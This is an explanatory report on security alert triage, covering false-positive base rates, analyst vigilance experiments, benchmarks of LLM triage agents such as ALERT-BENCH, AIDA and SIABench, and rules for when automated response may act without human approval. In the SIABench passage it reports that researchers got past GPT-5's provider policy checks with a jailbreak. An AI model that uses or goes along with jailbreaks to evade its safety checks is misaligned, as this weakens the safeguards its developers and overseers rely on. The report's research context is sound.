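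Interviewees attributed most of their unwanted alerts to benign triggers. One described a surge of unusual network traffic caused by a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either. The researchers concluded that a false-alarm rate like 99% is a poor measure of a detection tool, because the tool may be working as intended.

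### What a working SOC's alerts contained

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) quantifies these categories at a University of Illinois supercomputing centre, where a nine-person SOC protects more than 17,000 users. The centre's network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The researchers sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

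| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The study identified failed attempts by taking the alerts that the centre's automatic blocking system had acted on and removing those with a known innocent cause. Two of the centre's analysts helped find benign triggers, and the study counted only clear cases, so its 49% figure for benign triggers is a minimum. The unknown group may include false alarms, further benign triggers and even missed attacks.

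The precision of these alerts is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, and about 27% if failed attempts count too. A published false-positive figure is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of an attack behind it.

A single intrusion caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in the top row. In November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The scanning and password guessing triggered all the alerts, and the break-in itself triggered none. An analyst recognised the attack about three and a half hours after the first alert. The other two successful attacks in the period raised 12 alerts and one, so counting alerts gives a noisy intruder far more weight than a quiet one.

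Even with so many false alarms, the network alerts did not catch every attack. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four came to light through account owners or other outside sources.

The 49% share could be much lower at a different SOC, or at the same SOC in a quieter year. About 2.6 million of the benign triggers were logging failures, which are faults in the monitoring, not suspicious behaviour. Another 2.7 million came from outside firms testing the centre's security, mostly during the search for the Log4j software flaw in early 2022. The centre also runs an unusually open research network, and the study did not cover alerts from software on individual devices.

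Newer data show a similar imbalance. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examined about 30 million alerts from two clients of an outside SOC over 390 days from June 2022. The SOC reported 42 incidents. The 30 million alerts include those from rules the SOC had switched off as too noisy, so its analysts saw fewer.

Precision can be much higher later in the process. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system for securing a company's AI agents, in which two automated tiers choose which sessions people review. Reviewers judged 34% of these sessions to be real problems, 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity such as authorised security testing, and 49% to be false positives. The most common real problem was exposed credentials, which occur much more often than intrusions, so the 34% is not comparable with Yang and colleagues' 0.01%.

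### Grouping alerts into incidents

Axelsson's inputs to Bayes' rule are open to challenge. He assumed that a detector judges small, fixed pieces of activity one at a time, but acknowledged that the right unit of analysis was unsettled.

Grouping events into larger units does not by itself raise precision. If the example network merged every ten related events into one, it would have two malicious units among 100,000, which is the same base rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, false alerts would fall from 10,000 a day to 1,000, which would save work, but true alerts would fall by the same proportion.

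Grouping raises precision when it combines separate pieces of evidence. If two detectors with the rates above both fire on the same event and their errors are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 99 × 99 and precision reaches 16%. With three detectors it reaches 95%. But the errors may not be independent. The clerk's holiday can produce a foreign address, a new device and a login at an odd hour, and these three alerts are hardly better evidence of theft than one.

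Uetz and colleagues tested ranking an alert higher when many alerts, or many different rules, fired on the same machine at around the same time. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them. Ranking by the rules' own severity levels would have put about 29 there. About 4.7% of the alerts in that top tenth were true, about ten times the rate in the full list, but an analyst reading it would still find about 20 false alerts for every true one.

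Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, although the method also did well on the one with real business activity. The best-performing version uses alerts that arrive after the one it is ranking, which can delay the ranking by 30 minutes, about as long as the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports. A version that uses only earlier alerts ranks them immediately but less well.

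Even when alerts are grouped into incidents, they can overwhelm a team. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations faced up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. The paper also separates how urgent an incident is from whether it is real, since a real attack with little impact can reasonably wait behind a more dangerous one.

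### Adding local context

A leave calendar would settle the clerk's case, and a list of approved scanners would remove many of the supercomputing centre's benign triggers. But such context is hard to keep complete. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts but weren't on the SOC's list of known scanners. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other units or the SOC's own staff had set up but not documented. Outside SOCs may have even less context because clients may withhold network diagrams and logs. Alahmadi and colleagues also heard that analysts at such firms forward many doubtful alerts as a precaution.

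SOCs often write local knowledge into a detection rule as an exclusion, such as "ignore this program". *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the exclusions that depended on a file's path or name, 64% would let an attacker without special privileges evade the rule by choosing the right filename.

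An exclusion added to stop false alarms can therefore cause a rule to miss a real attack later. The study covers a shared repository, so it does not measure how often individual SOCs clean up their own copies or how often attackers exploit these gaps.

### Writing better rules

A few bad rules can cause most of the noise. At the SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied, about 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day, while a small minority created most of the work. One noisy rule looked for attempts to open the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web application platform. Most of its false positives involved servers that did not run ColdFusion. The improved rule also checks the server's reply and fires only if the request succeeded.

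One of the SOC's analysts rewrote a selection of noisy rules along these lines, and over 27 days in production the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts than the originals. On a public test dataset, they found the same successful attacks. Part of the drop came from limiting repeated alerts about the same activity and ignoring failed attempts, so the rules did not necessarily make 98% fewer separate mistakes. Wording a rule also involves the same trade-off as setting a threshold. Broader rules, written to catch variations of an attack, raised more alerts in three of the six groups compared.

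If the example network's false-positive rate fell by 98% and its detection rate stayed the same, the network would still produce 200 false positives a day, and only 9% of its alarms would be real.

### Making each check cheaper

Axelsson set a target of at least 50% precision because he assumed that a single security officer with other duties would soon stop trusting a detector that was usually wrong. If checking an alert takes very little effort, a much lower precision may be acceptable.

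At a precision of 0.2%, the example network needs about 506 investigations to find one malicious event. Analysts who take 30 minutes on each would need 253 hours. At the $0.10 per investigation that Li and colleagues reported for their agent, the same work would cost only about $51. Cheaper investigation doesn't change the base rate, and the agent must still reach the right verdict. It also doesn't help an organisation that acts on alerts without investigating them. If the example network disabled an account on every alert, it would disable about 505 over harmless activity for each one involved in an attack.

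## Error rates of human analysts and AI agents

Triage has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of attack alerts that the analyst or agent closes, and the false-escalation rate is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst or agent passes on. Most measurements for people come from laboratory tasks that simplify a SOC's work, and most for AI agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers.

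### Vigilance and rare targets

People who watch for infrequent signals tend to miss more of them the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Security analysts work long shifts and see very few attacks, so both effects could apply to them.

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested the effects of time on watch and signal rarity together. Twenty-four volunteers from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area watched columns of IP addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. New lines appeared eight or sixteen times a minute, and the volunteers pressed a key when the newest line matched another in its column. Matches appeared in 5% of updates for half the volunteers and in 20% for the rest. The team first presented the experiment in a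 2014 paper, also called *Cyber Vigilance*.

| Matches caught | Minutes 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow updates, rare matches | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| Fast updates, rare matches | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| Slow updates, common matches | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| Fast updates, common matches | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Average | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

The detection rate held at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped. It fell from 83% to 72% on average when targets were rarer, and from 89% to 66% at the faster pace. Fewer than 1% of responses were false alarms.

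Each of the first four rows is based on only six people. In the slow condition with rare matches, the six were shown a total of 24 matches in each ten-minute period, so the final fall from 96% to 75% is a difference of five matches. One group's performance did not decline. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that a program could find exact matches perfectly, but they meant the task to represent a new kind of attack that no detector recognises yet.

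*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is a second test of how rarity affects detection, this time in email. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by a similar amount. Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a "prevalence paradox": the more attacks the software filters out, the more likely a person is to miss one that gets through. Each participant at the 1% rate saw only about three attacks, and the job was office work rather than alert triage.

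An experiment with alerts much like the payroll clerk's found no clear effect of the rarity of real alerts on how often people missed them. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, recruited 52 people through computing courses, mailing lists and the IT security office at a US university. Each person judged 50 alerts, all for accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. A playbook listed travel times and explained common innocent causes, such as a VPN. One group had 25 real alerts in its queue, and the other had seven.

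| Group average | 25 of 50 alerts real | 7 of 50 alerts real |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations | 80% | 42% |
| Decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole queue | 14.0 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

The difference in the share of real alerts escalated was not statistically significant, and the medians, 83% and 86%, differ in the opposite direction. Precision and time differed significantly. Layman and Roden suggest that the second group escalated too readily, and one participant described escalating doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. But the smaller share of real alerts in the second queue would be enough to cause the fall in precision. Someone who escalates 78% of real alerts and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% on the first queue and 39% on the second. The participants on the second queue were slower but apparently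 no worse at telling real alerts from false ones.

### Whether attention fades

Performance does not always fall with time on watch. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes an experiment in which 25 people, most with some years in cyber security, worked for an hour across three screens. They watched for flickering icons on one, rated alerts on another, and looked for charts that crossed a threshold on the third. Performance improved over the hour when the difficulty was fixed at its highest level, but fell when the difficulty rose steadily from lowest to highest.

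The improvement may mean that participants were still learning the task, and the fall may only mean that the task got harder. The scoring also complicates the result. Guidetti and colleagues count a miss when someone takes a wrong action and treat doing nothing as a separate case, so a participant who stopped paying attention and did nothing might have lost few points.

Detection can show a real fall without a loss of attention. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they tell signals from noise, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before responding. Someone who becomes more cautious about raising the alarm will catch fewer signals even if their sensitivity is unchanged. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that vigilance researchers have often attributed the decline to lost sensitivity when they could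 not distinguish it from a change in criterion using their data.

False alarms would normally show whether a drop in detections came from lost sensitivity, which raises them, or from caution, which lowers them. This test fails when there are almost no false alarms. On the scale used earlier for the clerk's files, where harmless events average 12 and malicious ones 28, a threshold of 24.6 catches 80% of malicious events. Raising the threshold to 26 cuts that to 69%, matching the size of the drop in Sawyer's task, and reduces false alarms from 0.08% of harmless events to 0.02%. Sawyer's volunteers saw about 2,500 harmless updates in total in ten minutes, so false alarms would fall from about two to fewer than one, a change too small to detect.

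Skinner and Giesbrecht offer no new data, so how much of the decline comes from caution is still unclear. Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts, which makes sense if people become less attentive over time, but different instructions or rewards might work better if they have become too cautious.

Triage also gives people more chance to investigate a doubtful case than any of these tasks did. The participants judged most items within seconds, whereas a tier 1 analyst can search the logs for half an hour or phone the clerk. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did. The closest figure for practising analysts is perhaps from the Cloud Security Alliance's trial, in which unaided analysts were wrong about a third of the time, but the trial used only two alerts, which is too few to give a general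 error rate.

### Five agent designs on ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues published the most detailed test of unaided agents in October 2026. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs from a network under attack through a working SIEM. The agent receives one alert, chooses its own searches to find the relevant records, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from routine activity such as mail logins.

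Five designs each investigated every alert once. All used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search tools, but they organised the model's reasoning differently. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then an answer in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
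| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, missed the fewest attacks and processed about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per alert. Extra computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,000 tokens per alert and did worst.

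Most of the missed attacks could have been found with the same model and tools. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs, and the other 26 were missed by all five. Tsegai and colleagues therefore examined the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to see where the designs went wrong.

### Why the agents missed attacks

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search did return records. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that had found no records.

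An empty result shows only that nothing matched the search. If an agent looks for the clerk's login under the wrong account name or in the wrong hour, it will find nothing whether or not a thief has the password. None of the five designs checked whether it had searched widely enough before closing the alert. This omission is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless, so investigations that found no records also led to 937 correct dismissals.

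Searching for longer could make errors more likely. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. When ReAct and Direct-Prompt both found records on the same attack alert, they escalated about equally often. ReAct's main problem was that it ended up with no records more often than Direct-Prompt did. These are associations, though, and an attack that leaves few records may be harder to recognise.

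Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into errors, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but introduced 132. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals into escalations, while Chain-of-Verification dismissed attacks that it had already found. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving any new records, so it was reinterpreting the same evidence.

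The designs also did not require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. A closed alert may not be reviewed again, so a careful investigator would search harder before closing one. Four of the five designs ran fewer successful searches before closing alerts than before escalating them. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

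### AIDA's investigator, challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among an investigator, a challenger and a judge. All three are language models with separate instructions. An ordinary program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.

The investigator gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. The challenger sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The judge then decides or asks for another round of searching. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, and either an innocent explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert to dismiss it.

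In one case, an account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The investigator called this an attack, with 95% confidence, because the logins came too fast for a person typing. The challenger replied that none of the logins had failed or come from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

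On the same 1,247 alerts, also using GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 of the harmless ones (1.2%). It took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert.

The challenger and the judge measurably reduced false escalations but did not measurably contribute to the drop in misses. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time dismissing a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. Without those reversals, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts and missed the same seven attacks. In a smaller comparison with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone and the full system each missed four. When the researchers removed the judge and let the challenger decide, false escalations rose from one to nine. Removing only the challenger made no statistically significant difference.

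The fall in misses therefore probably came from how the investigator worked. Its instructions describe dismissal as the riskier decision, tell it to try other search terms when a search finds little, and warn that a lack of supporting records doesn't make an alert harmless. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It always found at least one record before deciding on an attack alert.

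### Limits of the ALERT-BENCH results

Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test came from reconnaissance, in which an attacker looks for a way in. Of the 225 alerts, 126 came from an attacker guessing the addresses of hidden web pages, and another 94 from checks for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. Only two alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges, a much more serious event, and AIDA missed one of them. It also missed all three alerts from scans for open services. These numbers are too small for a conclusion, but a miss rate of 3.1% for web reconnaissance is weak evidence about later stages of an attack.

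The sample was also easier to sort than the agents' results suggest, because the type of alert was almost enough to separate attacks from harmless activity. Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught two more attacks than AIDA, with no false escalations. Nobody could have known this without the correct labels, and on another network the same errors might be mostly harmless.

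AIDA's designers had also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. One of those instructions to the investigator is that, for reconnaissance, the alert text may be the only signal. This is good advice for this sample but may help less against an intruder using a stolen password.

Results from a second scenario, whose attacks included data theft and password cracking, are somewhat reassuring. With its instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of 317 harmless ones. With only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. In the missed case, the investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had tried only once, so it found only the original alert. The challenger and the judge accepted the verdict based on the same incomplete evidence.

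Accuracy also varied by model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with openly available weights, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert comparison. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attacks but escalated 31 of the 246 harmless alerts. Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of the attacks.

### SIABench and other tests

Newer models have done much better on a different triage test. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, whose triage part contains 135 network alerts, 55 of them real. The agent receives each alert with a recording of the network traffic behind it and decides whether the alert is true or false.

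| Model | Real alerts missed (of 55) | False alerts treated as real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

The gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 shows how quickly an error rate can go out of date. Better models may explain part of the difference between the SIABench and ALERT-BENCH results, but SIABench also gives agents the relevant traffic, while ALERT-BENCH agents had to find it and failed most often at that step.

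Full investigations were harder. The other part of SIABench has 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which file the attacker downloaded and how they hid it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of 11 models, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident but got every answer right in only eight incidents. One early error could lead to several missed questions, as when an agent failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic and could not answer later questions about it.

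GPT-5 at first failed on some tasks because they triggered its provider's policy checks. Jajodia and colleagues bypassed the checks with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. A working SOC would need a more reliable solution, since an agent that refuses to examine malware leaves the alert unresolved.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* tested four smaller models, running each 100 times on one half-hour of logs that contained an attack and 100 times on another that did not. No model identified the attack in any run when given only the alert and a summary of the logs. When a workflow let the models search the logs, GPT-5-mini identified the attack in all 100 runs, Qwen3 30B in 95, Claude 3 Haiku in 94 and Gemma 3 27B in 81.

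The models could also answer "uncertain", and GPT-5-mini did so in all 100 harmless runs. A SOC that escalated uncertain cases would therefore gain nothing from the model's perfect record on the attack. Claude 3 Haiku correctly called the harmless logs benign in 89 runs. Repeating two cases 100 times measures how consistent a model is on them, but gives little idea of how it would do on others.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses production alerts. Several of the researchers work for the security vendor Fluency Security. Their system, like AIDA, splits an investigation between specialised agents. On alerts that needed action, it had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The system took about two and a half minutes per alert, more than three times as long as the single agent.

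According to Tsegai and colleagues, two other benchmarks cover related skills. CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. In ExCyTIn-Bench, agents search security logs to answer questions about an attack. Neither tests whether agents can judge if an alert deserves escalation, so neither can provide a miss rate for triage.

### The same error rates in a working queue

Attacks make up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH and 41% in SIABench, but only about 20 of the 10,020 alerts in the example network's daily queue. If AIDA had the same error rates on that queue as on ALERT-BENCH, it would escalate 19.4 of the 20 attacks (20 × 0.969) and 117 of the 10,000 harmless alerts (10,000 × 12 ÷ 1,022). Its precision would be 14% (19.4 ÷ 136.8), compared with 95% on ALERT-BENCH.

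| Error rates taken from | Attacks caught, out of 20 | Harmless alerts escalated a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 11.9 | 10 | 55% |
| AIDA's investigator alone | 19.4 | 421 | 4% |
| AIDA | 19.4 | 117 | 14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet on SIABench | 19.6 | 875 | 2% |

The challenger and the judge look more valuable in the example network than on the benchmark. Together they corrected only 31 of 1,247 benchmark verdicts, but in the example network the same correction would spare analysts about 300 wrong escalations a day. Direct-Prompt has by far the highest precision, but would be a poor choice for most organisations because it would close alerts for eight real attacks a day.

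These projections are rough. AIDA's 12 errors among 1,022 harmless alerts are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.7% to 2%, which would put its precision between 9% and 22%. GPT-5 made no errors on SIABench's 80 false alerts, but a model with a true error rate of 3.7% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. That rate would mean about 370 wrong escalations a day. The projections also assume that the example network's alerts are as easy as the benchmark's. An alert about a clerk on holiday abroad is probably harder to judge than one about a routine mail login.

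A precision of 14% may still be workable. AIDA would send analysts about 137 cases a day. At 30 minutes each, these would take 68 hours, and the team of ten has 80 hours available. Running AIDA on the whole queue would cost about $1,100 a day.

The analysts would then face a queue in which 14% of the cases were real, the same share as in Layman and Roden's second group. If they caught 69% of the real cases, as those participants did on average, the two stages together would catch only 13 of the day's 20 attacks. Professionals with more time and better tools may do much better, but an agent's miss rate is the miss rate of the whole process only if the analysts catch every attack it passes on.

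### Comparing people with agents

None of the studies discussed here, including the trials of AI assistance, gave the same alerts to people and to agents working alone. The 14 security professionals and researchers in SIABench only rated the wording and labelling of its questions. AIDA's 3.1% and the 31% average miss rate of Layman and Roden's second group are not directly comparable, because the alerts, evidence and time limits differed.

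A fair comparison would give analysts and agents the same alerts and the same ways to investigate them. If an analyst can check the leave calendar or ring the clerk, the agent needs an equivalent, such as access to travel records. Tsegai and colleagues note that AIDA lacked information about account roles and approved maintenance. Analysts and agents would also need the same possible answers, since an "uncertain" option can hide errors of either kind.

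The share of attacks in the queue is the hardest part to get right. If an agent assesses each alert independently, researchers can measure its error rates on a sample rich in attacks and then recalculate precision for a realistic queue, as above. This method is unreliable for human analysts because they may miss more attacks when attacks are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Researchers need to test them on a realistic queue over a normal shift.

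At the example network's base rate, a test with 100 attack alerts would need about 50,000 alerts in all. AIDA could process them for about $5,500. Analysts spending 30 minutes on each alert would need 25,000 hours, or more than 300 working days for the team of ten.

A cheaper design would plant simulated attacks in a SOC's normal work. The team of ten investigates about 160 alerts a day by hand. Planting one attack a day would keep attacks below 1% of those alerts and provide 100 test cases in just over three months. An agent could judge the same alerts separately, with neither the agent nor the analysts seeing the other's verdicts.

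Planting attacks would also provide correct answers that don't depend on the analysts. Wei and colleagues scored their system against the decisions that analysts had made in production. This method counts every analyst decision as correct, so it can't measure human error and would penalize an agent for correctly disagreeing with an analyst.

The attacks would have to include stolen passwords and movement between machines as well as reconnaissance, and the agent would need a current model. The models in these tests are all considerably older than the best available at the end of 2026, so their miss rates may overstate how often a new agent would fail. Measuring by how much would require running the test again.

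## When a system should act without asking

An AI agent could conclude by 03:14 that a thief has logged in as the payroll clerk, but the thief can keep using the account until someone or something disables it. If the agent needs approval and nobody is on duty until morning, reaching that conclusion early helps very little. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance which actions the system may take without approval.

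### The argument from speed

The case for automatic response has four premises:

1. Intruders spread from the first machine within minutes.
2. People take longer than that to respond.
3. The delay is costly.
4. A wrong action is cheap to undo.

If all four are true, waiting for approval risks a large loss to avoid a small one. *Speed Is a Trap* (Berrey, 2025) reports that Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, told the Wall Street Journal that defence with a human in the loop would be too slow. Berrey accepts that people can't keep up with the volume of alerts but thinks full autonomy would lead to disaster.

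Many criminal intruders move fast. CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time, the time from first access to reaching another machine, of 29 minutes. Spies who stay hidden for months do not move this fast, and it is often unclear from an alert which kind of intruder caused it. Intruders can also do harm without spreading. Microsoft reports that more serious incidents now begin with malicious code on the device itself, where disabling the user's account does not stop the attack.

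Microsoft gives the example of QNET, a direct-selling company. At 09:23:20, two detectors in Microsoft's Defender security software fired on a workstation where a malicious script had started running. Defender's AI models connected the alerts and chose to isolate the machine at 09:25:02. A playbook started 14 seconds later, and by 09:25:28 the workstation could reach nothing except Defender. The decision took 102 of the 128 seconds, and the isolation took only 12.

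Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords. That is plausible, but the attacker had shown no sign of spreading before the isolation, so nobody knows what a ten-minute delay would have changed. The case is also a single success chosen by Microsoft, which sells the product.

Human delay varies more than advocates of autonomy suggest. In AFCEA's *The Intent Architect* (2026), the technology journalist David Geer calls a 20-minute approval window "an eternity" against an autonomous attacker, but he gives no measurement to support the 20 minutes. In the clerk's case, most of the delay came from waiting for the day shift. If an agent has already investigated, a person on duty only has to read a summary and approve an action, perhaps within two minutes. Human delay is therefore a stronger reason to let a system act without asking when a small team goes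 home at night than when a SOC is staffed around the clock. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, similarly says in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that automatic isolation matters most where security teams are short of resources.

People under time pressure can also choose badly. Booker and Musman (2020) observe in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* that analysts' hurried reactions sometimes do more harm than the attack.

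The harm from delay depends on what the intruder can reach. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant quoted by CSO Online, argues that isolating one laptop at once can prevent an attack on the whole company. He adds that isolation preserves evidence, since the intruder can no longer send commands to delete logs, while the security team keeps its own connection to the machine. The harm from delay includes only the extra damage done while the system waits for an answer. This is much smaller than the total damage from a breach, part of which may already be unavoidable when the alert appears.

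The claim that mistakes are easy to undo is the weakest of the four. Microsoft states that a customer's security team can reverse every automatic action in its attack disruption feature, the part of Defender that isolated QNET's workstation. But reconnecting a machine doesn't recover the hours its user lost. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, a Microsoft representative named Tamir acknowledged that isolating machines over a false ransomware alarm would significantly disrupt a business.

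Even a correct action can cause problems if nobody knows the system took it. CSO Online describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of a spreading intruder and started an emergency escalation to security leadership.

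### How far the two sides disagree

Advocates and sceptics of autonomy agree more than their slogans suggest. In SC Media's *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, Curt Aubley, whose company Sevii sells autonomous defence, argues for responding at machine speed without a human in the loop. But in the same article, the SOC team reviews and approves isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems.

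Steve Durbin of the Information Security Forum, a membership association, wants human approval to be the default for any AI that can act on a company's systems. But in SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, he accepts that automated containment can be vital in the first seconds of an attack. He wants the system to hand control to people when its confidence drops or the stakes rise.

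Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that a person should be able to review or interrupt any action that could affect essential systems. He said reversible precautions, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions, can start before the investigation ends.

Governments recommend much the same limit. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, published guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reports that the guidance calls for human approval of actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

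People still disagree about which systems count as high-value and what the machine should do when nobody answers. Answering either question requires comparing particular actions.

### Ranking actions by reversibility and reach

The harm a mistaken action can do depends on how quickly and completely the organisation can undo it (its reversibility) and how many people and systems it affects (its reach).

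| Action | How to undo it | Who a mistake affects | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Remove a firewall rule | Usually nobody, if no one in the organisation uses the address | Act alone |
| Isolate a laptop | Release it from the console | One person | Act alone, with a time limit |
| Disable an account | Enable it again, though missed work stays missed | One person, or many if the account runs a shared service | Act alone on ordinary accounts |
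| Delete a file | Restore a backup, if there is one | Everyone whose device holds the file | Quarantine it, and ask before deleting |
| Disconnect a site | Restore the link, perhaps by sending a technician | Everyone at the site | Ask first |

Disconnecting a site is in the last row of the table because it stops everyone's work at once. If only reversibility mattered, it would come before deletion, since an office can be back online in minutes while a deleted record may be gone for good. Quarantine is the milder alternative to deletion, in which the software moves the file to a locked folder where it cannot run.

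The target can matter more than the type of action. Isolating a domain controller, a server that checks passwords for the whole network, would lock out far more people than isolating a laptop. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) explains that Defender therefore automatically isolates only staff workstations. On domain controllers and similar servers, Defender blocks particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves essential functions running. Trend Micro, another security supplier, recommends excluding critical devices from certain response actions.

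*High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2018) ranks actions by their benefit and by the "regret" they might cause. It recommends automating low-regret actions even against unconfirmed threats, requiring oversight for disruptive actions against serious threats, and investigating further before taking disruptive actions against unconfirmed threats. It also notes that many organisations insist on approving their own automated responses but let antivirus vendors take the same actions without any insight into how the vendor decided.

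One way to find low-regret actions is to check whether anyone in the organisation uses what the system would block. *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) applies this test to warnings that organisations share about suspicious addresses, websites and files. If nobody in the organisation has ever used an address, blocking it is unlikely to disrupt anything, even if the warning is wrong. In pilot work, up to 99% of incoming warnings that were not obvious false positives passed this test. Analysts could then spend their time on the rest, such as a warning about a website that staff use every day.

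### A rule for acting alone

A simple calculation turns the ranking into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the case is a real attack, *L* the loss the organisation avoids by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the loss it suffers by acting when there is no attack.

If the system waits, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. If it acts, it pays *C* only when there is no attack, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to:

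act alone if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

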